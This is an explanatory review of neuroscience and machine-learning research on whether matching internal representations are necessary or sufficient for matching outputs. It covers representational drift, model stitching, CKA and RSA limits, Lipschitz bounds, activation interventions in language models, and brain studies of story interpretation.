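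### How behaviour could survive drift

The same arithmetic may partly explain how mice keep performing well while their neural activity drifts. If a readout takes one weighted sum of the activity of 100 neurons, that activity can change in 99 independent directions without affecting the sum. On average, only 1% of a random change's squared size lies along the one direction that does affect it.

Driscoll and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a decoder trained on one day's activity could still tell the two types of trial apart better than chance on later days, though less accurately as time passed. Many neurons had gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only about 5% had switched to the opposite preference. Lost preferences weaken the signal that a fixed decoder uses, while switched ones would push the decoder towards the wrong answer.

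Driscoll and colleagues think a more accurate readout would probably have to change along with the neurons, as the second layer does in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. If the brain works this way, its representations and readout both change while its behaviour stays the same, so aligned representations are not necessary for aligned outputs.

Alternatively, the important part of the representation may not change. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule and colleagues, 2020) discusses how a simple pattern spread across many neurons could survive large changes in individual cells. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) looked for such patterns in six monkeys that repeated the same reaching movements for up to two years. The researchers recorded about 100 neurons at a time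 in three areas involved in planning, making or sensing movement.

The neurons within reach of the electrodes changed over time, so Gallego and colleagues could not compare them one by one. They reduced each day's activity to between 8 and 15 main patterns, depending on the brain area, and used linear maps to make the patterns from two days as similar as possible. In one monkey's motor cortex, patterns from different days were on average 93% as similar as patterns from the same day, compared with 38% without the maps. With the maps, a decoder trained on one day predicted hand movements almost as well on another, even after two years.

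These results favour the view that, in areas close to the muscles, the same movement requires the same patterns of activity up to a linear map, which is a weak form of necessity. But the maps would also hide any real drift that was linear. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is difficult to assess how likely such drift is. They also cite artificial networks that accurately reproduced monkeys' muscle activity but developed patterns like those in the monkeys' brains only when researchers constrained the networks. Gallego and colleagues expect activity to be less stable in regions further from the muscles, so their results do not contradict the findings from parietal and olfactory cortex.

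### What a sample of neurons can establish

Gallego and colleagues recorded about 100 neurons, but they estimate that at least a million respond during a task like theirs. A sample this small can show that some neurons changed their responses, but not whether the change affected behavior. In the two-neuron example, an investigator who recorded only the first neuron would see its rate rise from 20 to 30 but could not tell whether the muscle was about to contract.

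A small sample of neurons cannot prove that information has disappeared, either. In the maze experiment, decoders performed better with 100 neurons than with 30. Schoonover and colleagues followed an average of about 60 neurons per mouse for the full 32 days, so a classifier that fails on those neurons might succeed on the whole piriform cortex. A close match between samples is also inconclusive, because the brains may differ in their unrecorded neurons.

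Mistaking one neuron for another between recordings can also look like drift. But Schoonover and colleagues found that, within the same sessions and the same set of neurons, responses to odours the mice smelled every day drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones. Errors in identifying neurons should have affected both about equally. Changes in hunger or attention could also cause drift, but they would tend to fluctuate around an average, whereas the drift kept accumulating.

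### Visual cortex, human judgments and shared profiles

Studies of people usually sample voxels from functional MRI, not individual neurons. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, compared brain responses to animals, ordinary objects and objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow. People judge that the cow-shaped mug is not an animal, and neural networks could predict such judgments. But in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, activity for the lookalikes was similar to activity for real animals and distinct from activity for ordinary objects of the same kind.

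The networks therefore agreed with people's judgments without matching this part of their visual cortex. This is a counterexample to necessity if the networks are compared with that region alone. It is weaker evidence about the brain as a whole, because later regions presumably help people classify the mug as a mug, and the networks may match those regions better. Researchers also haven't settled what this part of the cortex represents. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* found that the region's responses to animals depend on how closely the animals' faces and bodies resemble those of humans, not on biological classification.

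Comparisons between people show more agreement. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. They compared one visual region in one person, such as the primary visual cortex, with each of 19 visual regions in another person. The 19 RSA scores form the region's alignment profile. Each region's profile was highly consistent across people and distinct from those of other regions. For some regions, the profile also resembled the pattern of physical connections that other researchers had mapped in 1,065 people.

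Höfling and colleagues then calculated profiles for 47 vision models and found that none matched a human region's profile as well as another person's brain did. Models with almost equal scores for a single region often had very different profiles. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, were the most similar overall to the visual cortex, but their profiles matched the human ones poorly for most regions. Similarity to one region is therefore weak evidence that a model processes images as people do.

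The consistency between people is reasonable evidence against the view that brains that behave alike can be organised in almost any way. But it doesn't show that aligned behaviour requires aligned representations, because the consistency could come from people sharing genes, patterns of development and much of their visual experience. Höfling and colleagues also did not compare the viewers' behaviour, and their profiles cover only visual regions. People who interpret the same story differently may still differ at later stages of processing.

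Voxels also hide differences between neurons. If one neuron in a voxel stops responding to a video and another starts, the voxel's activity may stay the same, so two people can have matching scans without matching neurons. Scans are also noisy, which partly explains why the best models, measured by linear predictivity, predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's scans did. The average of the other nine people's scans predicted it substantially better than one person's scans did.

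## Whether matching representations guarantee matching outputs

Whether matching representations guarantee matching outputs depends on the readout, so two papers can correctly reach different conclusions. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega consider what the best possible readout could do with a representation, and prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Braun and colleagues consider what each network's own readout does with a representation, and find that similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't sufficient because two linear networks can have the same hidden activity and compute different functions.

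The earlier pair of networks with swapped last-layer weights for "cat" and "dog" have the same representation but different functions by Braun and colleagues' standard. They are functionally similar by Almudévar and Ortega's standard, because a new readout trained on either hidden layer could tell cats from dogs equally well. Almudévar and Ortega state that their definition requires only that "perfect" readouts would give equivalent predictions, not that existing ones do.

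### What the best readout could extract

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar if neither adds any information about the correct answers, Y, once the other is known. Their definition of representational similarity has the same form, with the input X in place of Y:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Each representation then contains exactly as much information about the input as the other. If the photograph determines the correct answer, and Z₂ contains no information about the photograph beyond what Z₁ contains, then Z₂ contains no additional information about the answer either. The same holds with Z₁ and Z₂ exchanged, so matching representations are sufficient for equal information about the answer in every task where the answer depends only on the input.

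By a similar argument, two representations that are functionally similar on a fine-grained task are also functionally similar on a coarser one. If they hold the same information about an animal's breed, they hold the same information about its species, because the breed determines the species. The reverse can fail, since two representations can both separate cats from dogs when only one of them distinguishes the breeds. Reconstructing the whole input is the most fine-grained task, and representational similarity is functional similarity on that task.

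This standard is very loose. In a deterministic network, it requires only that each representation can be calculated from the other, however complicated the calculation. A photograph and a copy encrypted with a fixed key would qualify, although no simple readout could find a cat in the encrypted copy.

Usable information makes the standard stricter by counting only what a permitted family of readouts, V, can extract. Let H(Y | Z) be the lowest average penalty that any readout in V can achieve when it sees Z, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Then

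usable information = H(Y | nothing) − H(Y | Z)

Suppose two hidden units hold a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the task is XOR, which asks whether exactly one of them is 1. An unrestricted readout always succeeds, so it has one bit of usable information. A linear readout can do no better than give both answers equal probability, so it has none. Adding a third unit that holds "a and b" gives the linear readout one bit, because a + b − 2(a and b) is the correct answer. The unrestricted readout gains nothing from the third unit because it can already compute that value from a and b.

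The sufficiency result still holds under this restriction if one permitted map ψ turns Z₁ into exactly Z₂, another turns Z₂ into Z₁, and any composition of permitted functions is also permitted. For any readout h of Z₂, the readout h(ψ(Z₁)) then gives the same output for every input. However, someone has to add ψ to the first network. Otherwise, that network keeps using its own readout, which the theorem does not constrain.

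Almudévar and Ortega compared representational and functional similarity across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. They measured representational similarity by how well a permitted map could reconstruct each layer from the other, and functional similarity by stitching. The stitching score was the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's own accuracy. For both measures, they kept the lower of the scores from the two directions. As representational similarity approached 1, the share of pairs with a stitching score above 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also scored above 0.95, which fits the claim that representational similarity is not necessary for functional similarity.

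The rule about coarser tasks also held, with rare exceptions that the researchers attribute to noise in training the connectors. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are sorted into 100 classes within 20 broader groups, layers were at least as interchangeable for the groups as for the classes. All the networks were supervised image classifiers, and each comparison stayed within one broad type of architecture. A hybrid can also score 0.95 while misclassifying different photographs than the original does.

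### What successful stitching shows

Almudévar and Ortega also claim that two representations are functionally similar exactly when each can be stitched perfectly into the other's readout, meaning that the hybrid's average loss equals the receiving network's own. Both directions matter because a layer can always be stitched into a later layer of the same network, using the layers in between as the connector, but the reverse can fail if the later layer has discarded information that the earlier one held. In their experiments, accuracy often differed between the two directions.

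One direction of this equivalence holds. If Z₁ contains all the information that Z₂ has about the answers, a flexible enough connector can deliver it to the best readout for Z₂. The proof of the other direction has a gap because it compares only average losses. Suppose two networks tell cats from dogs in photographs, half taken by day and half by night. One is always right by day and gives both answers equal probability at night, and the other does the reverse. Each has an average loss of half a bit. A connector that passes "cat", "dog" and "undecided" unchanged from one to the other produces a hybrid with the same average loss, so stitching adds no loss in either direction. But each representation identifies only the animals that the other cannot. The other direction does hold when both networks solve the task perfectly, because each representation then contains all the information needed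 to answer correctly.

Two networks that can be stitched together may use different evidence, even on a perfectly solved task. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify handwritten digits by background colour and another to classify them by shape. On images where each digit always had its own background colour, they could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the hybrids were more accurate than the shape network alone.

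The colour network might have passed on some trace of the digits' shapes, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of colour, stitched it into a network that reads grey digits, and trained and tested the connector between them on the patches. The digit reader was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the hybrid was 100% accurate on the patches. Stitching also worked when random vectors in ten clusters replaced the first network's activity. The connector apparently needs only ten separable groups that it can map to the digit reader's ten outputs.

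These results are consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's definition, because colour and shape each determine the label when they always occur together. But if a 3 appeared on the background that normally goes with 7, the colour network would output 7 and the digit network would output 3. A perfect stitching score therefore doesn't guarantee matching outputs on inputs that break the correlation.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a test that should catch such cases. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it does the real image. They train the connector to reproduce the second network's responses to these artificial images, then test the hybrid on real ones. If the first network uses only colour, its artificial images must have the right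 colours but need not contain digits. The second network then responds to them differently than it does to real digits, so the connector learns the wrong map.

This test separated networks that relied on different cues much better than ordinary stitching did. It also suggested that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less like ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had found. But Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that stricter versions of the test can miss an alignment that exists. Images generated from noise are unlike anything the second network saw in training, which may explain some of the disagreement.

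### When both systems share a readout

If two systems share a readout g, equal representations always produce equal outputs. The readout is the same when an engineer edits one layer of a network and freezes everything after it, or compares one network's activity on two inputs.

For near matches, the output gap is at most K times the representation gap, where K is the readout's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number for which

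‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ K‖z − z′‖

for every pair of representations. Suppose K is 10 and two representations are 0.1 apart, so their scores differ by at most 1. If the scores are for the classes in an image classifier, the difference between any two of them can change by at most √2, or about 1.41. A class that leads by more than that will still win.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, extend the bound to stitching. They use the best linear map to predict the second network's representation from the first's, and feed the prediction to the second network's readout. Taking the square root of both sides of their result gives

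hybrid's error ≤ second network's error + K × prediction gap

where the errors and the gap are root-mean-square averages over inputs. The reasoning is short. The predicted representation misses the real one by the prediction gap, the readout magnifies the miss by at most K, and the second network's own error comes on top. If that error is 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and K is 2, the hybrid's error is at most 0.7.

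They also derive a limit on how much the average errors of the two original, unstitched networks can differ. The limit assumes that the first network's architecture could imitate the connector followed by the second network's readout, and that each network has reached the lowest error its architecture allows. So this guarantee again concerns what a good readout could achieve. Even two networks with equal average errors can disagree about individual inputs.

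In practice, K can be enormous. If each of ten layers magnifies differences by a factor of at most 2, the only guarantee is that K is at most 1,024. The true value may be far smaller, but it is hard to calculate for a deep network. A readout that outputs only yes or no has no finite K.

### A near-perfect score and a task at chance

Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA and RSA closely track reconstruction by rotation and scaling in simple fully connected networks, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91. But their theorem requires an exact match, and even when CKA is 0.99, the small part of the representations that doesn't match can contain all the information a task needs.

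The earlier cats and cars example showed that silencing a unit may hardly affect CKA. A more extreme version connects that failure to the Lipschitz bound. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, which gives four inputs. The full system holds 10a in one unit and 0.1b in another. In the silenced system, the second unit is always zero.

| a | b | Full system | Silenced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10, 0.1 | 10, 0 |
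| 1 | −1 | 10, −0.1 | 10, 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −10, 0.1 | −10, 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −10, −0.1 | −10, 0 |

In the full system's table of similarities, every entry is 100.01 or 99.99, apart from its sign. In the silenced system's table, every entry is 100 with the same sign. Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 160,000. The sizes of the two tables are 400.000002 and 400, so

CKA = 160,000 / (400.000002 × 400) ≈ 0.999999995

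Both systems can report a correctly on all four inputs. The full system can also report b correctly on all four, because a readout can check the sign of the second unit. The silenced system has the same activity for b = 1 and b = −1, so any readout gives both the same answer and is right on exactly two of the four inputs.

Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number moves CKA closer to 1 and changes neither result, so no CKA threshold below 1 can guarantee that two systems support the same outputs. Other measures also give these two systems high scores. RSA with straight-line distances is about 0.999999999, and the silenced system predicts 99.99% of the variation in the full one. The angular Procrustes score is lower, at 0.994, but most investigators would still call that an excellent match.

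The Lipschitz bound holds in this example and explains the failure. The two representations are 0.1 apart on every input, but a linear readout that turns 0.1b into b has to multiply the second unit by 10. It outputs b for the full system and 0 for the silenced one, so the outputs differ by 1, which is 10 times 0.1. Insulla and colleagues remark that representations similar by alignment measures are also similar by stitching, but this is informative only when the readout does not have to magnify small differences this much.

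Noise limits how small a useful signal can be. If each unit had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, checking the sign of the full system's second unit would give the right answer only 54% of the time, while reports of a would be barely less accurate. The example is therefore more realistic for artificial networks, which calculate precisely, than for brains. But a signal can make up a small share of a brain region's activity and still be well above the noise. Cloos and colleagues' optimized noise could reach a CKA near 1 with monkey recordings before it carried the task information, so high scores can occur despite this kind of loss in real data too.

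Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) give a more general explanation in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They define a task as a list of target numbers, one for each input. For each task, they fit a linear readout to each system, with a penalty on large weights, then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products. They prove that this sum, averaged over many random tasks and normalised, equals linear CKA. A high CKA therefore means that the two systems' best readouts agree on average across these tasks.

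The average gives far more weight to some tasks than to others. Both readouts in the example produce the same strong output when the task is to report a. When the task is to report b, the penalty keeps the full system's output 10,000 times weaker than it is for a, and the silenced system produces no output. Losing b therefore lowers the average by only five billionths.

Harvey and colleagues also derive a score for the worst task instead of the average one. The score is zero in this example, but it is also zero when the full system is compared with itself, because no linear readout of its two units can compute whether a and b are equal. Comparing systems on particular tasks that matter to the investigator would probably be more useful, and Harvey and colleagues suggest this for future work. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees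 a small average difference between readouts, though the reverse does not always hold. This guarantee covers only the average difference. It is consistent with Cloos and colleagues' finding that high Procrustes scores guaranteed high CKA scores.

### Small signals in trained networks

Nobody had to train the full system, but ordinary training also produces networks in which an important feature accounts for little of the activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

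The networks learned both features perfectly, as measured on new inputs, and both mattered equally to the task. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A feature present in only 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the networks again learned both perfectly.

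To test whether these patterns of activity drove the outputs, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann calculated the average difference in hidden-layer activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added it to or subtracted it from that layer's activity. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without affecting its answers about the other feature. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change, so the readout was more sensitive in the direction that carried less variance, just as a readout of b has to magnify the full system's second unit.

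They also simplified the hidden layer by keeping only its largest principal components. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The simplified layer corresponds to the silenced system. They did not report its CKA with the original layer, but the score would probably be high because CKA gives little weight to low-variance components. Someone relying on that score could conclude that the simplified layer preserved the network's function, even though the network could no longer identify the hard feature.

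The hard feature sometimes accounts for more variance than the easy one. Some image-recognition networks with connections that skip layers gave the most variance to shape, even though they learned shape more slowly than colour. In the small networks, combining a common training algorithm with randomly switching off units sometimes produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. This makes it difficult to predict which features a similarity score will give little weight to, so testing each output is safer than relying on the score alone.

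### A language model with a partly matching state

*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) looked for a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers. The model writes one token at a time, and each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The key determines how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the content they receive. The researchers replaced these stored keys and values.

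The researchers told the model to answer as a terse emergency nurse and asked it why a sourdough starter had died. As it wrote, they replaced its stored keys and values with those from a separate run in which it answered as Priya, an anxious and apologetic programmer. They did this at all layers in one version and only at layers 9 to 20 in another. They then measured how similar the stored values were to those from each original run, and subtracted the similarity to the nurse run from the similarity to the Priya run.

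In layers 9 to 20, this score was 0.94 after full replacement and 0.89 after partial replacement, but the text differed. Full replacement produced 24.8 of Priya's typical words and phrases per 100 words, compared with 15.5 for partial replacement. It also produced more repetition, such as "three months, three months, three months", and a lower ratio of different words to total words (0.65, compared with 0.77).

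A second measure gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues calculated how much closer the model's activity at layer 28 was to Priya's typical activity than to the nurse's. The scores were 3.96 for full replacement, 3.83 for replacing layers 9 to 20 and 4.09 for replacing layers 21 to 31. But replacing layers 21 to 31 produced by far the most repetitive text, with a ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.39.

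These results are weak evidence against sufficiency because the scores cover only part of the model's state. Within the replaced layers, the stored values match Priya's because the researchers copied them. Outside layers 9 to 20, partial replacement scored only 0.12 to 0.13, while full replacement scored at least 0.87. The measure at layer 28 uses ten of 4,096 directions. Full replacement also left a mismatch between the stored history, which came from Priya's answer, and the newest token, which came from the altered run. Sun and colleagues say the cause of the repetition is unresolved.

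The measures of the text are also rough. "Three months" is on the list of Priya's phrases, so repeating it raises the count without making the answer more like hers. The experiment used one model, one pair of characters and one question, with ten answers per condition, each up to 50 tokens long. The comparisons of stored values used a single answer from each condition.

All the runs used the same model with the same weights, so they shared a readout. If two runs had matched in their complete state, including the newest token, the model would have assigned the same next-token probabilities in both, and their texts could have differed only through random sampling. The large differences in repetition more likely come from parts of the state that the scores left out.

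## Early processing that matches and later outputs that diverge

Two systems may match at an early stage and still produce different outputs, because most of their processing comes later. Researchers have reported this pattern in image classifiers, language models and people listening to stories. But many of their experiments compare one system under two conditions, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a match between two systems is sufficient for matching outputs.

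### One network, three kinds of picture

People recognise line drawings about as easily as photographs. Networks trained on photographs usually perform badly on drawings, yet some studies had found that these networks represent drawings and photographs similarly. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) investigated how both findings could be true.

The researchers used photographs of 42 objects, half natural and half manufactured. An artist made a detailed line drawing of each object and a rougher sketch with distorted outlines. They showed all 126 pictures to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that condenses the block's output, and three final layers that produce the class scores. It correctly classified 33 of the 42 photographs, six of the drawings and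 one of the sketches. People who labelled the same pictures online did well on all three kinds.

Singer and colleagues then used RSA at seven layers, making a table of the distances between the 42 objects for each kind of picture and correlating the tables. The correlation between photographs and drawings was low in the raw pixels, rose up to the fourth pooling layer, then dropped sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches was lower but followed the same course, falling close to zero by the last layer before the class scores. Drawings and sketches stayed similar throughout the later layers.

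Part of the early similarity comes from the network's architecture. In a copy of VGG-16 with random weights, the correlation between photographs and drawings also rose through the early layers. But it stayed high in the later layers, so the late drop in the trained network results from training on photographs.

This experiment mainly compares one network's responses to different pictures. The same readout labels them all, so identical activity at the fourth pooling layer would have produced identical labels. When a photograph and a drawing of the same object received different labels, their activity at that layer must have differed, despite the high correlation. RSA can miss this difference because each table compares photographs only with photographs, or drawings only with drawings. Suppose one unit's activity is 7 for a photograph of a cat and 3 for a photograph of a dog, and the readout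 labels a picture "cat" if the activity is above 5 and "dog" otherwise. If the drawings produce 4 and 0, the two activities still differ by 4, but the readout labels both drawings "dog".

Something like this probably happened in VGG-16. A linear classifier could tell natural from manufactured objects using the network's activity for drawings. But a classifier trained on the activity for photographs did not do reliably better than chance on drawings at any layer. The activity for drawings still contained some of the information, but in a form that a classifier trained on photographs could not use.

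In an odd-one-out task, 742 people judged which objects were most alike. Distances between the network's representations correlated with these judgments for all three kinds of picture, even in the last layers, although the network misnamed most of the drawings. The correlation was weaker for drawings than for photographs, and similarity judgments are themselves outputs, so this is only modest evidence that two systems with aligned representations can give different answers.

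Singer and colleagues ran two further experiments to test why the network failed. Line drawings mostly lack the texture that ImageNet classifiers rely on, so the first experiment used a VGG-16 trained on "stylised" ImageNet, in which the photographs' textures are altered to make shape a better guide to the label. For the second, they froze the original network up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the later layers on about 51,000 drawings from another collection.

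| Share named correctly | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 trained on photographs | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| VGG-16 trained on stylised images | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16 with late layers retrained on drawings | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Training on stylised images reduced the late-layer drop in similarity between photographs and drawings, and improved accuracy on drawings. Retraining the late layers while keeping the earlier ones frozen raised accuracy on drawings to the original network's level on photographs. The frozen layers therefore already contained enough information to recognise most of the drawings.

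Neither change produced a statistically significant improvement on sketches. Singer and colleagues suggest that the drawings used for retraining were too detailed to help, or that recognising sketches requires a way of processing an object's overall shape that this kind of network lacks. The weaker match between photographs and sketches in the early layers fits the second explanation somewhat better. If that explanation is right, the frozen layers were missing information that retraining the later layers could not supply.

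### The same kinds of picture in brains and newer networks

In people, the early match between photographs and drawings persists. Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023), in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, showed people photographs, drawings and sketches of 48 objects. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track changes over milliseconds. They then trained classifiers to distinguish objects using the brain activity recorded for one kind of picture, and tested them on the activity for another kind.

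The classifiers performed above chance in early visual cortex and later visual regions. Their accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared and remained above chance for most of the recording. The classifiers did better when the training and test pictures were of the same kind, so the brain's representation of an object depended partly on how the artist depicted it.

The brain classifiers told individual objects apart, while the VGG-16 classifiers separated natural objects from manufactured ones. The brain study also used only one photograph of each object, and the artist based the drawings on it, so its classifiers may have relied partly on matching outlines. The two studies therefore don't establish that people recognise drawings because their brains preserve a match that VGG-16 loses.

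Newer networks do better with abstract pictures. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested networks on 24 items, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a cartoon made of a few simple shapes, such as a fish built from an ellipse and a triangle. For each picture, they ranked the 24 pictures of another kind by how similar the network's activity was to its activity for the first picture. A rank of 1 means that the correct picture was the closest match, and random guessing would average 12.5. The best network, a version of DINOv3 trained on images without labels, averaged 2.2. Pajot and colleagues assign people a rank of 1 because the drawings are immediately recognisable.

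This test compares a photograph directly with a drawing of the same item, so it would detect the kind of shift that RSA can miss. In about half of the networks, a layer before the last matched photographs to drawings best, which is consistent with some of the match disappearing late in processing, as in VGG-16. Networks trained to classify images did worse than those trained in other ways, which also fits Singer and colleagues' account. However, the classifiers tended to have smaller training sets, so the effect of the training method is hard to separate from that of the data.

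### One story with two interpretations

*Same Story, Different Story* (Yeshurun, Swanson and Simony, 2017) provides more direct evidence about two systems because it compares different brains. Forty people listened to an 11-minute version of a J. D. Salinger story in which Arthur phones his friend Lee late at night because he cannot find his wife, while an unidentified woman lies next to Lee. Before listening, half were told that the woman was Arthur's wife, who was having an affair with Lee. The other half were told that she was Lee's girlfriend and that Arthur was paranoid.

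Both groups answered about 94% of factual questions correctly, but they gave different answers about the characters' motives, such as why Lee did not want Arthur to come over. The first group's answers fitted the affair 81% of the time, and the second group's answers fitted Arthur's paranoia 74% of the time.

Yeshurun and colleagues averaged each group's brain activity at every moment of the story, then measured the distance between the two averages in each voxel. They compared this distance with those they got after shuffling people between the groups. The groups did not differ systematically in auditory cortex, but they did in 2,009 voxels elsewhere, including the precuneus, the temporoparietal junction and parts of prefrontal cortex. Several of these regions are active when people think about what others believe or feel. In many of the voxels, the difference was larger at moments when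 independent raters expected the two groups to attribute different beliefs or emotions to the characters, though the correlations averaged only about 0.2.

A classifier used the activity of a single voxel to predict which introduction a person had heard, and was right 66% to 88% of the time, depending on the voxel. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen the voxels whose activity differed among the same 40 people.

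The two groups' activity in auditory cortex may have differed even though no significant difference was found, particularly since voxels can hide differences between neurons. However, a more recent study, *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, supports the idea that early responses depend little on context. For almost every unit it examined, there was a period of roughly 15 to 150 milliseconds in which the surrounding sounds had little effect on the response. Its method could have missed some effects of learning and memory.

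Later work confirms that interpretation affects brain activity but suggests that the effect is limited. In 2026, *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* reanalysed recordings of people listening to the Salinger story. Both groups shared recurring patterns of activity across auditory, language and default mode regions, including the precuneus. Other patterns differed modestly in timing between the groups. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026), in *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, played the same people a story twice. A plot twist in the middle meant that they interpreted the beginning differently the second time. Representations of the story shifted within the same person, which shows that such shifts do not depend on comparing different brains.

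People may also interpret a story differently without being told to. In *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity*, Finn, Corlett and colleagues (2018) played an ambiguous story to people who varied in how prone they were to paranoia. The similarity between listeners' activity in several brain areas depended on this trait.

In a companion experiment to the Salinger study, Yeshurun, Nguyen and Hasson (2017) varied the words instead of the introduction. For *Amplification of local changes along the timescale processing hierarchy*, they wrote two stories with the same grammar that differed in about a third of their words, such as "he" and "she" or "sobbing" and "laughing". Eighteen people heard each story. The two groups' brain activity differed least in and around auditory cortex and most in regions such as the precuneus and prefrontal cortex. When the researchers divided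 the voxels into five equal sets by the size of the difference, the average correlation between the groups was 0.51 in the most similar set and 0.35 in the least similar. Voxels that combine information over longer periods tended to differ more between the stories (r = 0.43).

Two control stories helped explain this pattern. One replaced words with synonyms, such as "sobbing" with "weeping", which changed the sounds as often but kept the meaning. The other scrambled the words within each sentence, which made the story hard to follow. With both controls, the difference in brain activity no longer grew from auditory cortex to the later regions. The late divergence therefore seems to depend on listeners forming two different coherent stories, not merely on hearing different words.

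### False examples in a prompt

Language models can also process two prompts similarly at first and then diverge. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of examples with either correct or consistently wrong labels, followed by a new item to label. If the prompt labels "tomato" and "garlic" as sports, a model may label "beet" as a sport too. The researchers tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets and one artificial dataset.

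The logit lens shows how each model's answer developed by applying the model's own final readout to the activity at earlier layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13. At the next layer, accuracy diverged on all but two datasets, continuing to rise with correct examples and falling with incorrect ones. The divergence occurred at layer 9 in one Pythia model and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2.

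Similar accuracy in the early layers does not show that the representations matched. Two prompts could produce different activity and still lead to equally many correct answers. But Halawi and colleagues also found that switching off GPT-J's later layers improved its answers after incorrect examples. This table gives its average accuracy on the 14 datasets, adjusted for any general preference the model had for particular labels:

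| Parts of GPT-J switched off after layer 16 | Incorrect examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Other processing units (MLPs) only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLPs process each token separately. Switching off the late attention heads had almost the same effect as switching off the late layers entirely. Applying the same readout to the activity at layer 16 therefore gave more correct answers than applying it to the model's final activity.

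Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They picked five that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. These heads made the false label more likely. Switching them off reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9%, with only a small loss of accuracy after correct examples. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five heads using only the artificial dataset, so their effect on the other 14 datasets is fairly good evidence that the same mechanism operates across tasks.

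The effect was much weaker in some other models. In GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers raised accuracy after incorrect examples by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. All the models had 20 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. As in the main VGG-16 experiment, the comparison is between two inputs to one system.

### Answers that a probe can find

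In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract information from a model's activity, to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They found the strongest signal at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

A probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On trivia questions, a probe of one Mistral model's internal activity scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. Even a probe of the activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, scored 0.76. But probes trained on one kind of task did not transfer well to tasks that required different skills, which suggests that the models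 have no single, general signal for truth.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether this signal could distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In some cases it identified the correct answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. Two models could therefore both contain enough information to identify the correct answer, even if only one of them gives it. The models would then match in what a new readout could extract, as in Almudévar and Ortega's definition of functional similarity, but their activity could still be very different.

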